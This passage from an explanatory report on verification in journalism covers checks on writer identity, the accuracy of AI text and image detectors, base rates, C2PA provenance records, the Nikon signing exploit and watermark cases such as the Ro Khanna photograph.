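The reporters compared two recordings of one event, which is normally a good method. AFP used it to expose Trump's altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival. But AFP relied on photographs taken by its own staff, while the Oregon Journalism Project relied on a video from someone who wanted Fai to win. The project seems to have treated the supporter's video as authentic and judged the viral clip against it, when it knew only that the two differed.

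Reporters should have given more weight to the source of the viral clip, a Somali television channel. They had good reason to be wary of End Wokeness, a partisan account whose post said that the people at the event were "not Americans", but the account had only passed the clip on. A reporter who looked for the earliest copy could have found the broadcast and asked the channel for the full recording, or asked somebody else who had been in the room. They had time, since three days passed between the interview with Fai and the story.

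### Checking the person

Newsrooms can check an article by finding its writer and a quotation by finding the expert. They have become stricter about both since 2025, and each kind of check now has a short track record.

An outlet could ask for payment details when it commissions an article rather than after publication, with almost no extra work. But this wouldn't stop fake columnists who write for free, or an impostor like the one who collected the fee from Science.

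It can also cast suspicion on honest people. Some writers use pen names. Blanchard asked to be paid through PayPal, but an honest freelancer may do the same in a country where foreign bank transfers are slow or expensive. A mismatch is a good reason for an editor to ask the writer about it, and an honest writer can usually explain it.

Calling the people quoted in an article has the best record of catching fakes, as the Goldiee case showed, provided the editor finds their phone numbers independently. At perhaps ten minutes a call, checking an article with six interviewees would take an hour.

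Sources who spoke in confidence are harder to check. A call from a stranger at a magazine may frighten a worker who has described abuses at a factory, and the worker may lose their job if a colleague answers. The writer can arrange the call, but then the editor is relying on the writer again. A recording or messages would help somewhat, although Bayer and Scharfenberg point out that AI can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio.

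Video calls are of limited use as a check. A freelancer whom The Tyee suspected readily agreed to one. A call may not show what the person looks like, because people can now use AI to change their faces live, as Bayer and Scharfenberg also note. Press Gazette asked "Rebecca Leigh" to send a picture of herself with a hand in front of her face. This test relied on a weakness of image generators, and such weaknesses tend not to last.

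Meeting writers in person would expose anyone using a false face, but a Toronto editor can meet only writers in or near Toronto. A strict requirement to meet would exclude honest writers in Lagos along with dishonest ones, and a magazine that wants reporting from Lagos needs the honest ones.

Official registers are quick and free to search and work well for checking doctors, but they don't help with cleaners or interior designers, who don't have to register. Reach's short list of approved experts disadvantages real specialists who aren't on it, and it wouldn't stop an impostor who uses an approved expert's name.

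Editors can also warn each other. With a permanent shared list of false writers, Edwards would not have had to search for another editor who knew his columnist. But a fraudster can quickly change names, and Press Gazette found another batch of likely fake experts only a month after it published its list. A list can also hurt the wrong person. If editors had added "Caroline Williams" to one after the fraud at Science, the real Williams would have lost work, not the impostor.

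Editors also can't tell from an identity check how someone wrote an article. Tobitt reports that Crikey removed a series of articles because a real writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, which broke Crikey's rules, and that the Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by an academic who admitted using AI. Both writers would presumably have passed a video call, a payment check and an in-person meeting.

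The hardest cases involve people who can't safely be named. A photographer who took pictures of the crackdown in Tehran could go to prison if credited by name, so a missing name isn't evidence of fraud. But the agency can know who the photographer is, speak to them and hold the original files without publishing their name. SalamPix's customers couldn't tell whether anyone in the distribution chain knew who had taken the pictures.

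## What can AI detectors tell an editor on deadline?

An AI detector returns a result in seconds, while calling six interviewees takes an editor about an hour. The best text detectors now make few mistakes on articles of ordinary length. Image detectors do much worse on the fakes that actually circulate, and neither kind can show whether a story is true.

### How detectors work

Most detectors learn to separate human writing from AI writing by training on large collections of each. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three text detectors in 2026. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that the software wrongly flags as AI and retrain it on those.

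GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much that varies through the text. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose is more predictable than most human writing. But a routine report on company results may also be predictable when a person writes it.

Image detectors check the pixels for traces of AI generation. Many image generators build a picture in a compact form and then expand it, which can leave faint patterns that no camera would produce. General-purpose chatbots can also sometimes flag a scene that contradicts what they have learned about the world.

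A detector usually gives a score, often from 0 to 1, and flags anything above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that AI wrote the article. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated that the threshold that best separated human from AI-written news was 0.24 for Pangram and 0.98 for GPTZero. At those thresholds, a score of 0.6 would count as AI on Pangram and human on GPTZero. An editor learns more from how often a detector is wrong than from the score.

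### How accurate are text detectors?

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including 300 news articles. They had four AI models write matching passages. These are the results for news:

| Detector | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% |
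| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa, a free open-source detector | 78% | 6–14% |

An editor who tries a free tool may get very different results from one who pays for Pangram. The test results also somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on these same texts.

Epoch AI tested detectors at their default settings on text from newer AI models, but the test included no news articles. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, though their false-positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Pangram caught all 297 AI passages written from a simple request, and GPTZero missed two. When the AI imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of passages and GPTZero 11%, and both missed about a quarter of the scientific ones.

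Experienced readers can spot AI-generated text nearly as well as software can. eSchool News (2025) describes a study that compared five detectors with five people who knew generative AI well and worked with language, such as teachers and editors. Only one detector, Pangram, beat all five people, and it was right 99.3% of the time.

A second detector doesn't always help settle a doubtful case. In their newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 news articles through GPTZero after Pangram classified half as human and half as AI-generated. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. Russell and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because the two tools treat partly AI-written text differently.

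Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, though Pangram lost less than the others, according to Chicago Booth, where Jabarian and Imas work. Detectors are therefore least reliable on the short comments that invented experts usually supply.

Even a detector with a low error rate can harm the writers it wrongly flags. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her writing sample because several detectors flagged it, though she said she had written it all herself (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). She has since changed her style. In an article excerpted by beSpacific, a Venezuelan-born scientist named Schnell says there is evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English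 speakers like him. Epoch AI took its human passages from well-known writers, so its good results don't measure how often detectors wrongly flag freelancers working in a second language.

### How accurate are image detectors?

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test for a picture desk. It evaluated 24 detectors and chatbots on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated in public, many of them as evidence for false claims about events. It also included 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects to measure false alarms.

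| Tool | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model | 60% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3, a general-purpose model | 57% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 sol, a general-purpose model | 41% | 1.7% |
| FakeVLM, a specialist model that explains its verdicts | 67% | 50% |
| B-Free, an image detector | 36% | 3.1% |
| Average of ten image detectors, including B-Free | 28% | 12% |

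A picture editor who relied on the average image detector would miss nearly three out of four fakes. FakeVLM caught the most, but it also flagged half of the real photographs as fake.

Detectors had done much better in earlier tests. One detector, PE-518, averaged 95% across eight earlier image collections but only 61% on the one Yu and colleagues assembled, where random guessing would score 50%. Many of the earlier images came straight from AI generators or from websites where people show off AI art. Images in the newer collection had often been through social media, and some were genuine photographs with one small change.

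Small changes were especially hard to detect. The collection includes 20 edited pictures whose originals are known, and for 17 of them, most of the tools accepted both versions as real. In one picture, reportedly submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone, AI had removed two parked vehicles from a shopfront. None of the 24 tools correctly told that picture apart from its original.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they can draw on knowledge of past events. Kimi correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing odd flames and letters and the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT classified the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. But this knowledge may help less with breaking news, and the models may already have seen some of the test images. Yu and colleagues did not test specialist forensic services such as Neuramancer,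 which examined Der Spiegel's SalamPix pictures.

Compression is another common source of error. Saving an image as a JPEG discards fine detail, including much of the detail that detectors examine. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system that combined five detectors and still misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 false alarms. The misjudged images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. In *TextRich* (2026), which evaluated detectors on text-heavy images, JPEG compression degraded the strongest detector's performance more than the other two kinds of processing tested.

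Detectors can also flag genuine photographs as synthetic after such processing. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on degraded real photographs for every method it tests, because a false accusation can harm a real person. It also finds that a widely used test collection overstates how well detectors work on pictures from the internet.

An editor can often improve a detector's odds of being right by asking for the original file. A staff photographer can easily supply it, but it may be impossible to get for an amateur's picture that has passed through several phones and a messaging app. Picture desks are most likely to want a detector's help with amateur pictures like these.

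People can also deliberately defeat image detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, demonstrated this on detectors that included a commercial one.

### Why the same detector can be useless or useful

Suppose 6 of the 60,000 pictures an agency receives in a day are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. That detector would be much better than any in the test by Yu and colleagues. It would still flag about 600 genuine pictures and about 5 fakes, so fewer than one in 100 flagged pictures would be fake.

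Now suppose an editor has a freelance pitch in an odd style from an unknown writer, and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI wrote it. A text detector with the same error rates flags it. Of 1,000 such pitches, AI would have written 300, and the detector would flag 270 of those. It would also flag 7 of the 700 that people wrote. The editor can now be about 97% sure that AI wrote the pitch.

| | Agency pictures | Doubtful pitches |
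|---|---|---|
| Total | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-made | 6 | 300 |
| AI-made and flagged | 5.4 | 270 |
| Human-made or genuine, but flagged | 600 | 7 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 97% |
| AI-made items among those not flagged | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 24 |

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (prior × catch rate) ÷ (prior × catch rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

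The "prior" is the chance, before anyone runs the detector, that an item is AI-made. It is 0.01% for the agency's pictures and 30% for the pitch. If the editor had no particular reason to doubt the pitch and put the chance at 1%, a flagged pitch would be AI-made slightly less than half the time.

The detector still helps the agency by reducing 60,000 pictures to about 605, and a flagged picture is some 90 times as likely to be fake as one chosen at random. Detection is also fast. *Fusion Under Component Failure* gives timings for two detectors that each took less than 0.06 seconds per picture on an Apple M4 Max chip, so even the slower one could check 60,000 in about an hour.

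Somebody then has to examine the 605 flagged pictures. At an hour each, this would take 76 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff could take a quick look at each picture instead, but after dismissing 100 false alarms in a row, they may not look very hard at the next one. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one in 11,000 genuine pictures.

These results depend on how common fakes are. If Melcher's estimate is right and 60 of the day's pictures are fake, the detector catches 54 of them and about one in 12 of its alarms is correct. If there were only 6 fakes, a detector with Gemini's measured error rates would catch 3 or 4 of them and raise more than 900 false alarms.

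An outlet can avoid most false alarms by testing only the pictures it is about to use. If it publishes 200 a day, a 1% false-positive rate produces about two false alarms, which one person could check. An agency could also test everything from a new supplier, or from one that another agency has warned it about, as Belga warned ANP about SalamPix. A warning makes it more likely that the supplier's pictures are synthetic, so each alarm deserves more attention.

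### AI-made and false are different questions

Wired ran its article by "Margaux Blanchard" through two AI detectors, and both rated the text as likely to be human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. If AI made up the story, as Wired concluded, both tools were wrong. Even a correct "human" rating would not have shown that the story was true, because a person could have invented it without AI.

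The opposite happened in August 2026 with two newspaper columns by real authors who had used AI. In one, Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann criticised Donald Trump's tariffs in the Financial Times. Readers complained in the comments that AI had written the column. Three days after publication, the paper added a note, quoted in Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*. The paper explained that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process.

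About ten days later, The Wall Street Journal published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. Social media users pointed to its style as a sign of AI writing and shared results from AI detectors. When the news outlet NOTUS asked Druckenmiller, he confirmed that he had used AI and said, "I write everything using AI now".

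The Journal did not add a note. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) quotes the editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, as saying that what matters is whether a column reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Gigot had known Druckenmiller's views for years and had no doubt the column was his genuine opinion.

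Gigot has a point, since important people have long put their names to columns their staff wrote. But Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed the use of AI, because audiences want to know. A short note would have met that objection without suggesting that the column was dishonest. Gigot's test also requires an editor to know who the author is, so it works for a famous investor whom the paper has dealt with for years but would be of little use with "Ervin B. Hoskins".

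In both cases the writer's own account was more informative than any detector result could have been. A detector might flag both a column that AI shortened and one that AI wrote from a single sentence, but it can't establish whose argument either contains.

Pictures raise the same problem. AFP's fact-checkers found Google's hidden watermark in both the sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait and the picture with the enlarged fire near Erbil. The watermark correctly showed that somebody had used Google's AI on both, but the scene in Kuwait was apparently genuine, while the enlarged fire misled viewers about how much had burned.

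Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick that enhancement can make a crowd look larger or a protest more violent. An editor therefore needs to know what AI changed, and the best way is to compare the picture with an earlier version. If a blurry original turns up and its source is reliable, the newspaper can print that instead.

Software can also cast doubt on an unaltered picture. In March 2026 a photograph showed the cemetery in Minab, Iran, being prepared for the burial of the girls killed in the strike on their school. The Guardian called the photograph one of the defining images of the conflict (Schonauer, 2026, *A Photo of Iran's Bombed Schoolgirl Graveyard Went Viral*). The chatbots Gemini and Grok identified it as a picture of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*. Researchers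 used satellite images to confirm that it was taken in Minab.

The chatbots had given the wrong place and event for the photograph. They had not called it AI-made, but their mistake could discredit it just as effectively. Full Fact investigated a different picture of the Minab graves that was AI-generated. An editor who vaguely remembered that "the Minab picture" was fake could easily have rejected the genuine one.

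Grok had similarly misidentified an agency photograph of a girl in Gaza in 2025, saying it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in 2014 and crediting a Reuters photographer. AP's Abdel Kareem Hana took the picture in Gaza City in July 2025, according to AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Grok sometimes apologised for the mistake and then repeated it. An editor with access to AP's archive could have confirmed the photograph's origin by finding the original there.

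Gemini's good result in the test by Yu and colleagues is consistent with its failure on the Minab photograph, because the test covered only whether AI had made or altered a picture, not where it was taken. A chatbot can be fairly good at the first task and still give a confident, made-up answer to the second.

### For and against using detectors

An editor could reasonably decide not to use detectors. Two gave Wired the wrong answer, and McGraw apparently lost a job because of several. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender discusses the difference between a system's measured accuracy and what its output means for a particular text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that some critics of Pangram's partnership with the newsletter platform Substack fear it will treat writers as "guilty until proven human".

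A newspaper that accepts AI-assisted columns from people it knows, as the Journal does, has little reason to run a column by Druckenmiller through a detector, because the result may not change what it does. Checking the facts and the author's identity would be a better use of the time.

These are good reasons not to treat a detector's result as conclusive, but weaker reasons not to use one at all. Pangram has become popular with journalists, and in spring 2026 it announced a deal with NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. Pangram's record on long texts is good enough to help an editor decide which of 20 unsolicited articles to examine first. The case for using detectors on pictures is weaker, though a flag may still prompt a busy editor to enlarge the image or ask for the original file.

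The editor should decide in advance what to do when a detector flags an article. The simplest next step is to ask the writer how they used AI, as NOTUS did with Druckenmiller. The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that they did not use AI to create or manipulate their submission, so its editors already have grounds to ask. Pangram still flagged 17 of the Post's guest articles as partly or wholly AI-written. When a writer's confirmation conflicts with a detector's result, an editor needs notes, drafts or a conversation with the writer to find out which is right.

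An editor also needs a plan for a clean result. Under the error rates in the pitch example, a clean result would lower the chance that AI wrote the pitch from 30% to about 4%. The freelancer could still have made up the interviews, so the editor would still need to check them. Wired was right to keep checking after its two detectors had found nothing wrong.

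## What can provenance records and watermarks tell an editor?

An editor can rely less on an AI detector's estimate if the camera or the AI tool left a mark in the file. Three kinds of mark are in use:

| Mark | Where it is | Who can forge it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | Text fields in the file | Anyone with photo software | Any program that resaves the file without them |
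| Signed C2PA record | Data attached to the file | Only someone who gets hold of a signing key or tricks a signing device | The same programs, or a screenshot |
| Watermark such as SynthID | In the pixels | Mainly someone with access to the AI tool that adds it | Heavy processing or a deliberate attack |

### Metadata that anyone can edit

News photographs carry text fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news trade. These fields hold the photographer's name, the caption, the credit line and the copyright notice. A field called Digital Source Type lets a supplier declare that AI made the picture. Four others can record the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt's author.

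An agency that fills in these fields can warn every later buyer with almost no effort, but hardly any published pictures carry the warning. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* covers 6,766 pictures from news sites in July 2026. One had the Digital Source Type field, and none had the other four. Most of the pictures had no IPTC metadata at all, so more than one may well have been AI-made.

Complete metadata doesn't protect an editor against a supplier who fills it in wrongly. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly check of news sites, ranks publishers by how often their pictures include the creator, caption, credit and copyright. In November the Berlin newspaper taz came first and Süddeutsche Zeitung second. Both had published SalamPix pictures, according to The Decoder. A fake with a caption, a copyright notice and the credit "SalamPix/ABACAPRESS.COM" would score as well as a real photograph, because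 Metawatch only checks that the fields are filled in.

### How C2PA works

C2PA is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and Sony. Its records, also called Content Credentials, make it hard to change a file or its history without leaving evidence. For a news photograph the process goes like this:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
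2. The camera puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the time, and signs the record with a secret key. It attaches a certificate that identifies the device or its maker.
3. Somebody crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA. The program adds an entry for the crop, calculates a hash for the new version and signs again.
4. A publisher may add its own signature before the picture goes online.
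5. An editor opens the file in a checking tool, which recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. It then looks for the certificate on a trust list, a register of certificates that the tool accepts.

A file with a valid provenance record can still include material that didn't come from a camera. At its summit in Toronto in April 2026, IPTC recorded a video on a Sony camera with C2PA, edited it in Adobe Premiere and inserted an AI clip that Adobe's Firefly had generated and signed. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada then signed the result as publisher. The whole chain passes the check, including the AI clip, so an editor has to read the record's entries as well as confirm that it is valid.

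A failed check can also have an innocent explanation. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) distinguishes several results:

| Result | What the editor learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and a tool on the trust list signed it | Whether the scene is real and the caption true |
| Modified | The file has changed since the last signature | Whether a website compressed it or a forger altered it |
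| Expired | The certificate has run out, so the checker can't confirm the signature | Whether the signature was good when somebody made it |
| Untrusted issuer | The certificate isn't on this checker's list | Whether the signer is a fraud or a legitimate company |
| No record | Nothing about the picture's origin | Everything |

Editors will most often find no provenance record. A picture may lack one because the camera was old, because somebody sent it through a messaging app, or because the agency's own software removed the record, so a missing record doesn't necessarily mean the picture is synthetic.

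### Who is behind a signature

Since the standard was revised in early 2025, the core signature has identified only the device or program that made it. Someone who copies a stranger's photograph and saves it in Photoshop can get a genuine Adobe signature, but an editor can't tell from it who saved the file.

An organisation can add a second signature that supplies its name and claims the picture as its own. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), wrote the specification for this signature. IPTC reported from Toronto that Tim Murphy of Pixelstream compared the core record to the nutrition label on a soup can and the CAWG signature to the brand on the front. Representatives from news, music, entertainment and advertising have drafted a statement that C2PA alone is insufficient.

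The lists of accepted certificates have also become stricter. Getting onto an earlier, interim list took little more than emailing a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026). Now only hardware and software that has passed a conformance programme can get a certificate for the official list. The programme sets rules for how a tool protects its keys and what it may sign automatically.

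While the old and new lists overlap, the same picture can pass a check against one list and fail against another. IPTC's checking tool shows results for three lists side by side. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum pointed out in Toronto that records made with early versions of the standard no longer work with recent checkers. A genuine photograph signed a few years ago can therefore fail, and an editor who doesn't know this might reject it.

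IPTC also keeps a list of verified news publishers, which lets a checker confirm that a signature belongs to the BBC, for example. According to IPTC, the list also includes AFP, CBC/Radio-Canada, DW, WDR, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The certificates "confirm organisational identity" and do not assess editorial position. This helps against impostors who put a broadcaster's logo on a fake clip. But DW and WDR had both published SalamPix pictures, and if either had signed one, the signature would have been valid.

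### How many pictures carry a record

Metawatch downloads up to 20 recent articles from each publisher and checks the main picture in each. On 1 November 2026 it analysed 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers. It found IPTC metadata in 9.9% of them and a C2PA record in 0.54%, or about 40 pictures. It found no IPTC metadata in any picture from 377 of the publishers.

Few of the signed pictures seem to be photojournalism. When IPTC listed the signers in July, it had found 15 pictures with C2PA records. OpenAI had signed six of them, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. IPTC had signed the other four, which were on its own website. None was signed with a news organisation's or a camera maker's certificate. In that sample, a C2PA record was a better sign that somebody had used AI or design software than that a photographer had been at the scene.

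These figures describe published pages, not the files that agencies deliver to editors. Before a picture reaches readers, it passes through the outlet's publishing system and usually a content delivery network (servers that send resized copies to readers), and either can remove the metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that a picture that lost its metadata on the way is hard to tell from one that never had any. IPTC thinks photographers and agencies "almost certainly" embedded much of the missing metadata, so an editor who opens an agency's original file may see much more of it than a reader does.

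No agency seems to publish what share of its pictures it delivers with a C2PA record. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a Japanese account of the field, 小寺 (2026) says that more of the photographs reaching broadcasters carry records as more cameras support C2PA, but gives no number.

The nearest figure comes from an AI-image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation, which found C2PA records in 5.8% of 31,734 checks, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). People presumably submit pictures they already doubt, so the share in an agency's database could be very different. When a file carried a record of AI generation, the tool's score for how likely the picture looked to be AI-generated reached 70 or more in only 39.9% of cases. A surviving record can therefore identify AI images that a detector would miss,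 and an editor can read it in a moment.

Publishers have long been losing metadata. The French company IMATAG found in 2018 that 80% of editorial images online had no embedded metadata, and Metawatch found 89.3% in September 2026. The Washington Post, El País and stern.de kept credits on some pictures in 2019 but now keep no metadata on any that Metawatch sampled. USA Today's share of pictures with metadata rose from 0% to 95%, so a publisher can evidently fix the problem. C2PA records go through the same software as credits, so a publisher that discards a photographer's name will probably discard the C2PA record too.

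### Who signs already

France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins daily since September 2025, which IPTC describes as a world first for daily news. At a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC (2026).

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, is testing signed photographs on its website and plans to add audio and video. Readers can open a "cr" mark beside a picture to see where it came from. A grant from BBC Media Action paid for two cameras that support C2PA. Two cameras can take only a small share of a national broadcaster's wartime pictures, so most presumably get their first signature in the office. A signature added there can show that Suspilne published a picture, but not what happened to the file before it arrived.

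The big agencies are further behind with video. AFP and the software company Dalet expect to finish a working video trial in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*). Reuters and Sony have shown a system that carries C2PA data through the editing and distribution of nearly live footage (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*).

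AFP tested signed photographs during the 2024 American elections. CEPIC's *AFP successfully tests a new technology* (2025) describes combining C2PA with an invisible watermark so that people could verify a picture wherever it appeared online. If a website removes the attached record, the watermark can still lead a checker to a stored copy of it. This would help with the stripping that Metawatch measures, provided that agencies store the records and checking tools look for them.

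The main obstacle to keeping provenance records now comes after the picture leaves the camera. Sony makes still cameras that sign pictures, and in 2025 it released what 小寺 calls the first camcorder to do so. Google's Pixel phones also record the IPTC source field inside a C2PA record, according to IPTC. But while Adobe Premiere preserves the provenance record, the specialised editing programs newsrooms use for news video do not, according to 小寺.

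Photo Mechanic, a program for sorting and captioning pictures, shows why adding support for provenance records takes so long. Photoshop controls a photograph from opening to saving, so it has an obvious point at which to sign the record. Photo Mechanic edits the metadata of files in many places and has no single such point, its founder explained in PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). In February 2026, its C2PA support had no release date. Kaptur concluded in April that most newsrooms could not yet keep an unbroken record from the camera to the audience.

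### The Nikon certificates

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III, a camera many professionals could afford. Within weeks, a user named Adam Horshack had got a Z6III to sign a picture that wasn't taken with a camera.

Horshack generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane and converted it to Nikon's raw format. He used a second Z6III, which had no signing function, to disguise the result as an ordinary camera file. He then got the image signed using the signing camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several exposures in one picture. It passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signature was cryptographically sound, but the camera had signed content it did not capture.

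Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that the company then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation works only if the checking tool looks up whether a certificate is still valid. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* noted that other checking sites continued to accept Horshack's fakes.

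Nikon users with genuine signed pictures also lost the certificates behind them. The service was still switched off in late August 2026, a year after the launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

An editor could hardly have discovered the flaw by inspecting a picture. The practical defence is to use a checker that keeps up with revoked certificates, and to judge whether a picture is plausible even when its signature is valid. The flying pug was obviously implausible, but a convincing picture of a missile strike would have been much harder to catch.

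### Staged scenes and old pictures

A forger doesn't need to break into a camera if he can put something false in front of it. The simplest method is to photograph an AI image on a screen. Sony's cameras record depth information, and its *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) says the company can verify that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a display.

That test won't detect a staged scene, because actors and rubble are three-dimensional too. If a militia arranges ten men in front of a burning car and takes a picture with a signing camera, everything in the record may be correct, including the time, even though the caption is deceptive. A reporter would have to find other pictures of the event or a witness to discover the deception.

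In a study of more than 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway, which IPTC summarised, readers generally trusted a publisher more when they saw more provenance information. The less trusted brands gained the most. This is encouraging for an honest local paper, but an outlet that signs staged pictures could benefit too.

Provenance records are better at showing what happened to a picture after it was taken. Adnan Hajj could not have added smoke to a signed photograph of Beirut without breaking the signature or leaving a record of the edit. Reuters could also have checked his other pictures against signed originals instead of withdrawing all 920.

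Most archive pictures have no provenance record from when they were taken. Hardly any cameras signed pictures in 2022, so a genuine photograph of that year's protests in Iran would lack a record, just as the suspect picture from Mahabad did. An agency can sign an old file today, but the signature would show only that the agency had the picture in 2026. An editor would still have to take the agency's word that it was taken in 2022.

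Suspilne, a broadcaster whose archive goes back to the 1920s, says its system lets people distinguish archive content from synthetic content. It does so only in the sense that the broadcaster vouches for the file. The signature adds no evidence about the film's origin, so the broadcaster must know from its own catalogue that the film is genuine.

### Watermarks and the Ro Khanna photograph

Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but Google's software can find. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or a change of file format that would remove a C2PA record. It survived Yahoo's processing of the false picture of Maduro in a cell. OpenAI now puts SynthID in its images too, and has its own tool for checking them.

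A positive result is strong evidence that somebody used one of these companies' tools. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because many image generators don't add this watermark and heavy editing may destroy it. A positive result also doesn't show how much the AI changed the image, as with the sharpened picture of the pilot in Kuwait.

On 28 November 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching a football game on television with his father. People questioned the picture, and the fact-checking site Lead Stories ran it through OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID watermark (*AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring*, 2026).

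The next day Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room. He posted another version with those photographs blocked out, and added that an odd-looking vent was "really like that". OpenAI's tool found no watermark in the second version, and Hive's AI detector rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Lead Stories compared the two versions and accepted his explanation.

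The watermark was correct, since Khanna had used an OpenAI tool on the picture. But a newspaper that reported "Khanna posts AI-generated photo" on that evidence would have misled its readers about an ordinary evening with his father. The second version was more informative than either check, because anyone could compare it with the first and see what had changed. An editor could have asked for it on the day of the post.

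This kind of false alarm will probably become more common as people use AI for small repairs. Many will not think of blurring a face as making an AI image, so they may deny in good faith that they used AI.

### Would C2PA have stopped SalamPix?

The SalamPix pictures passed from their makers through SalamPix, Abaca and four databases to newsrooms. If there had been a provenance record, it could have helped at several of these points.

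Some AI tools, including OpenAI's, attach a signed C2PA record to their images that identifies them as AI-generated. If the makers of the SalamPix pictures had used one of these tools and left the files unaltered, any later recipient could have read the record. But someone who intends to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't attach a record, or take a screenshot, which won't contain the record. Nobody has reported finding a C2PA record in any of the SalamPix pictures.

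SalamPix could have asked the photographer for files with a camera's signature. He would have had none for these pictures, because he got them from a Revolutionary Guards platform. SalamPix could also have signed the pictures itself with ordinary software. Abaca would then have received them with a valid record that began at an office computer rather than at a camera in the street.

C2PA could have helped most in the Abaca case, because an agency could require camera-signed files from a supplier whose photographers it doesn't know. That rule would have excluded the AI images, but also pictures from real photographers in Tehran with older cameras or phones, which Abaca presumably wanted most. The risk that signing poses to photographers' safety may be manageable, since the core signature identifies the device and not the person, but they might still worry that the authorities could trace the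 camera.

If Abaca had signed everything on arrival, the signatures would have made the pictures look safer without showing whether they were real. The European Broadcasting Union's News Pilot, a platform on which broadcasters exchange stories, signs new images using information that the source provides (EBU, 2024). A system like that would have protected the "SalamPix" entry in the source field from tampering, but would not have verified it. Kaptur describes a framework from more than 20 media organisations that tries to avoid this problem. It recommends signing at publication rather than on arrival, and checking outside material by hand before it enters the trusted collection.

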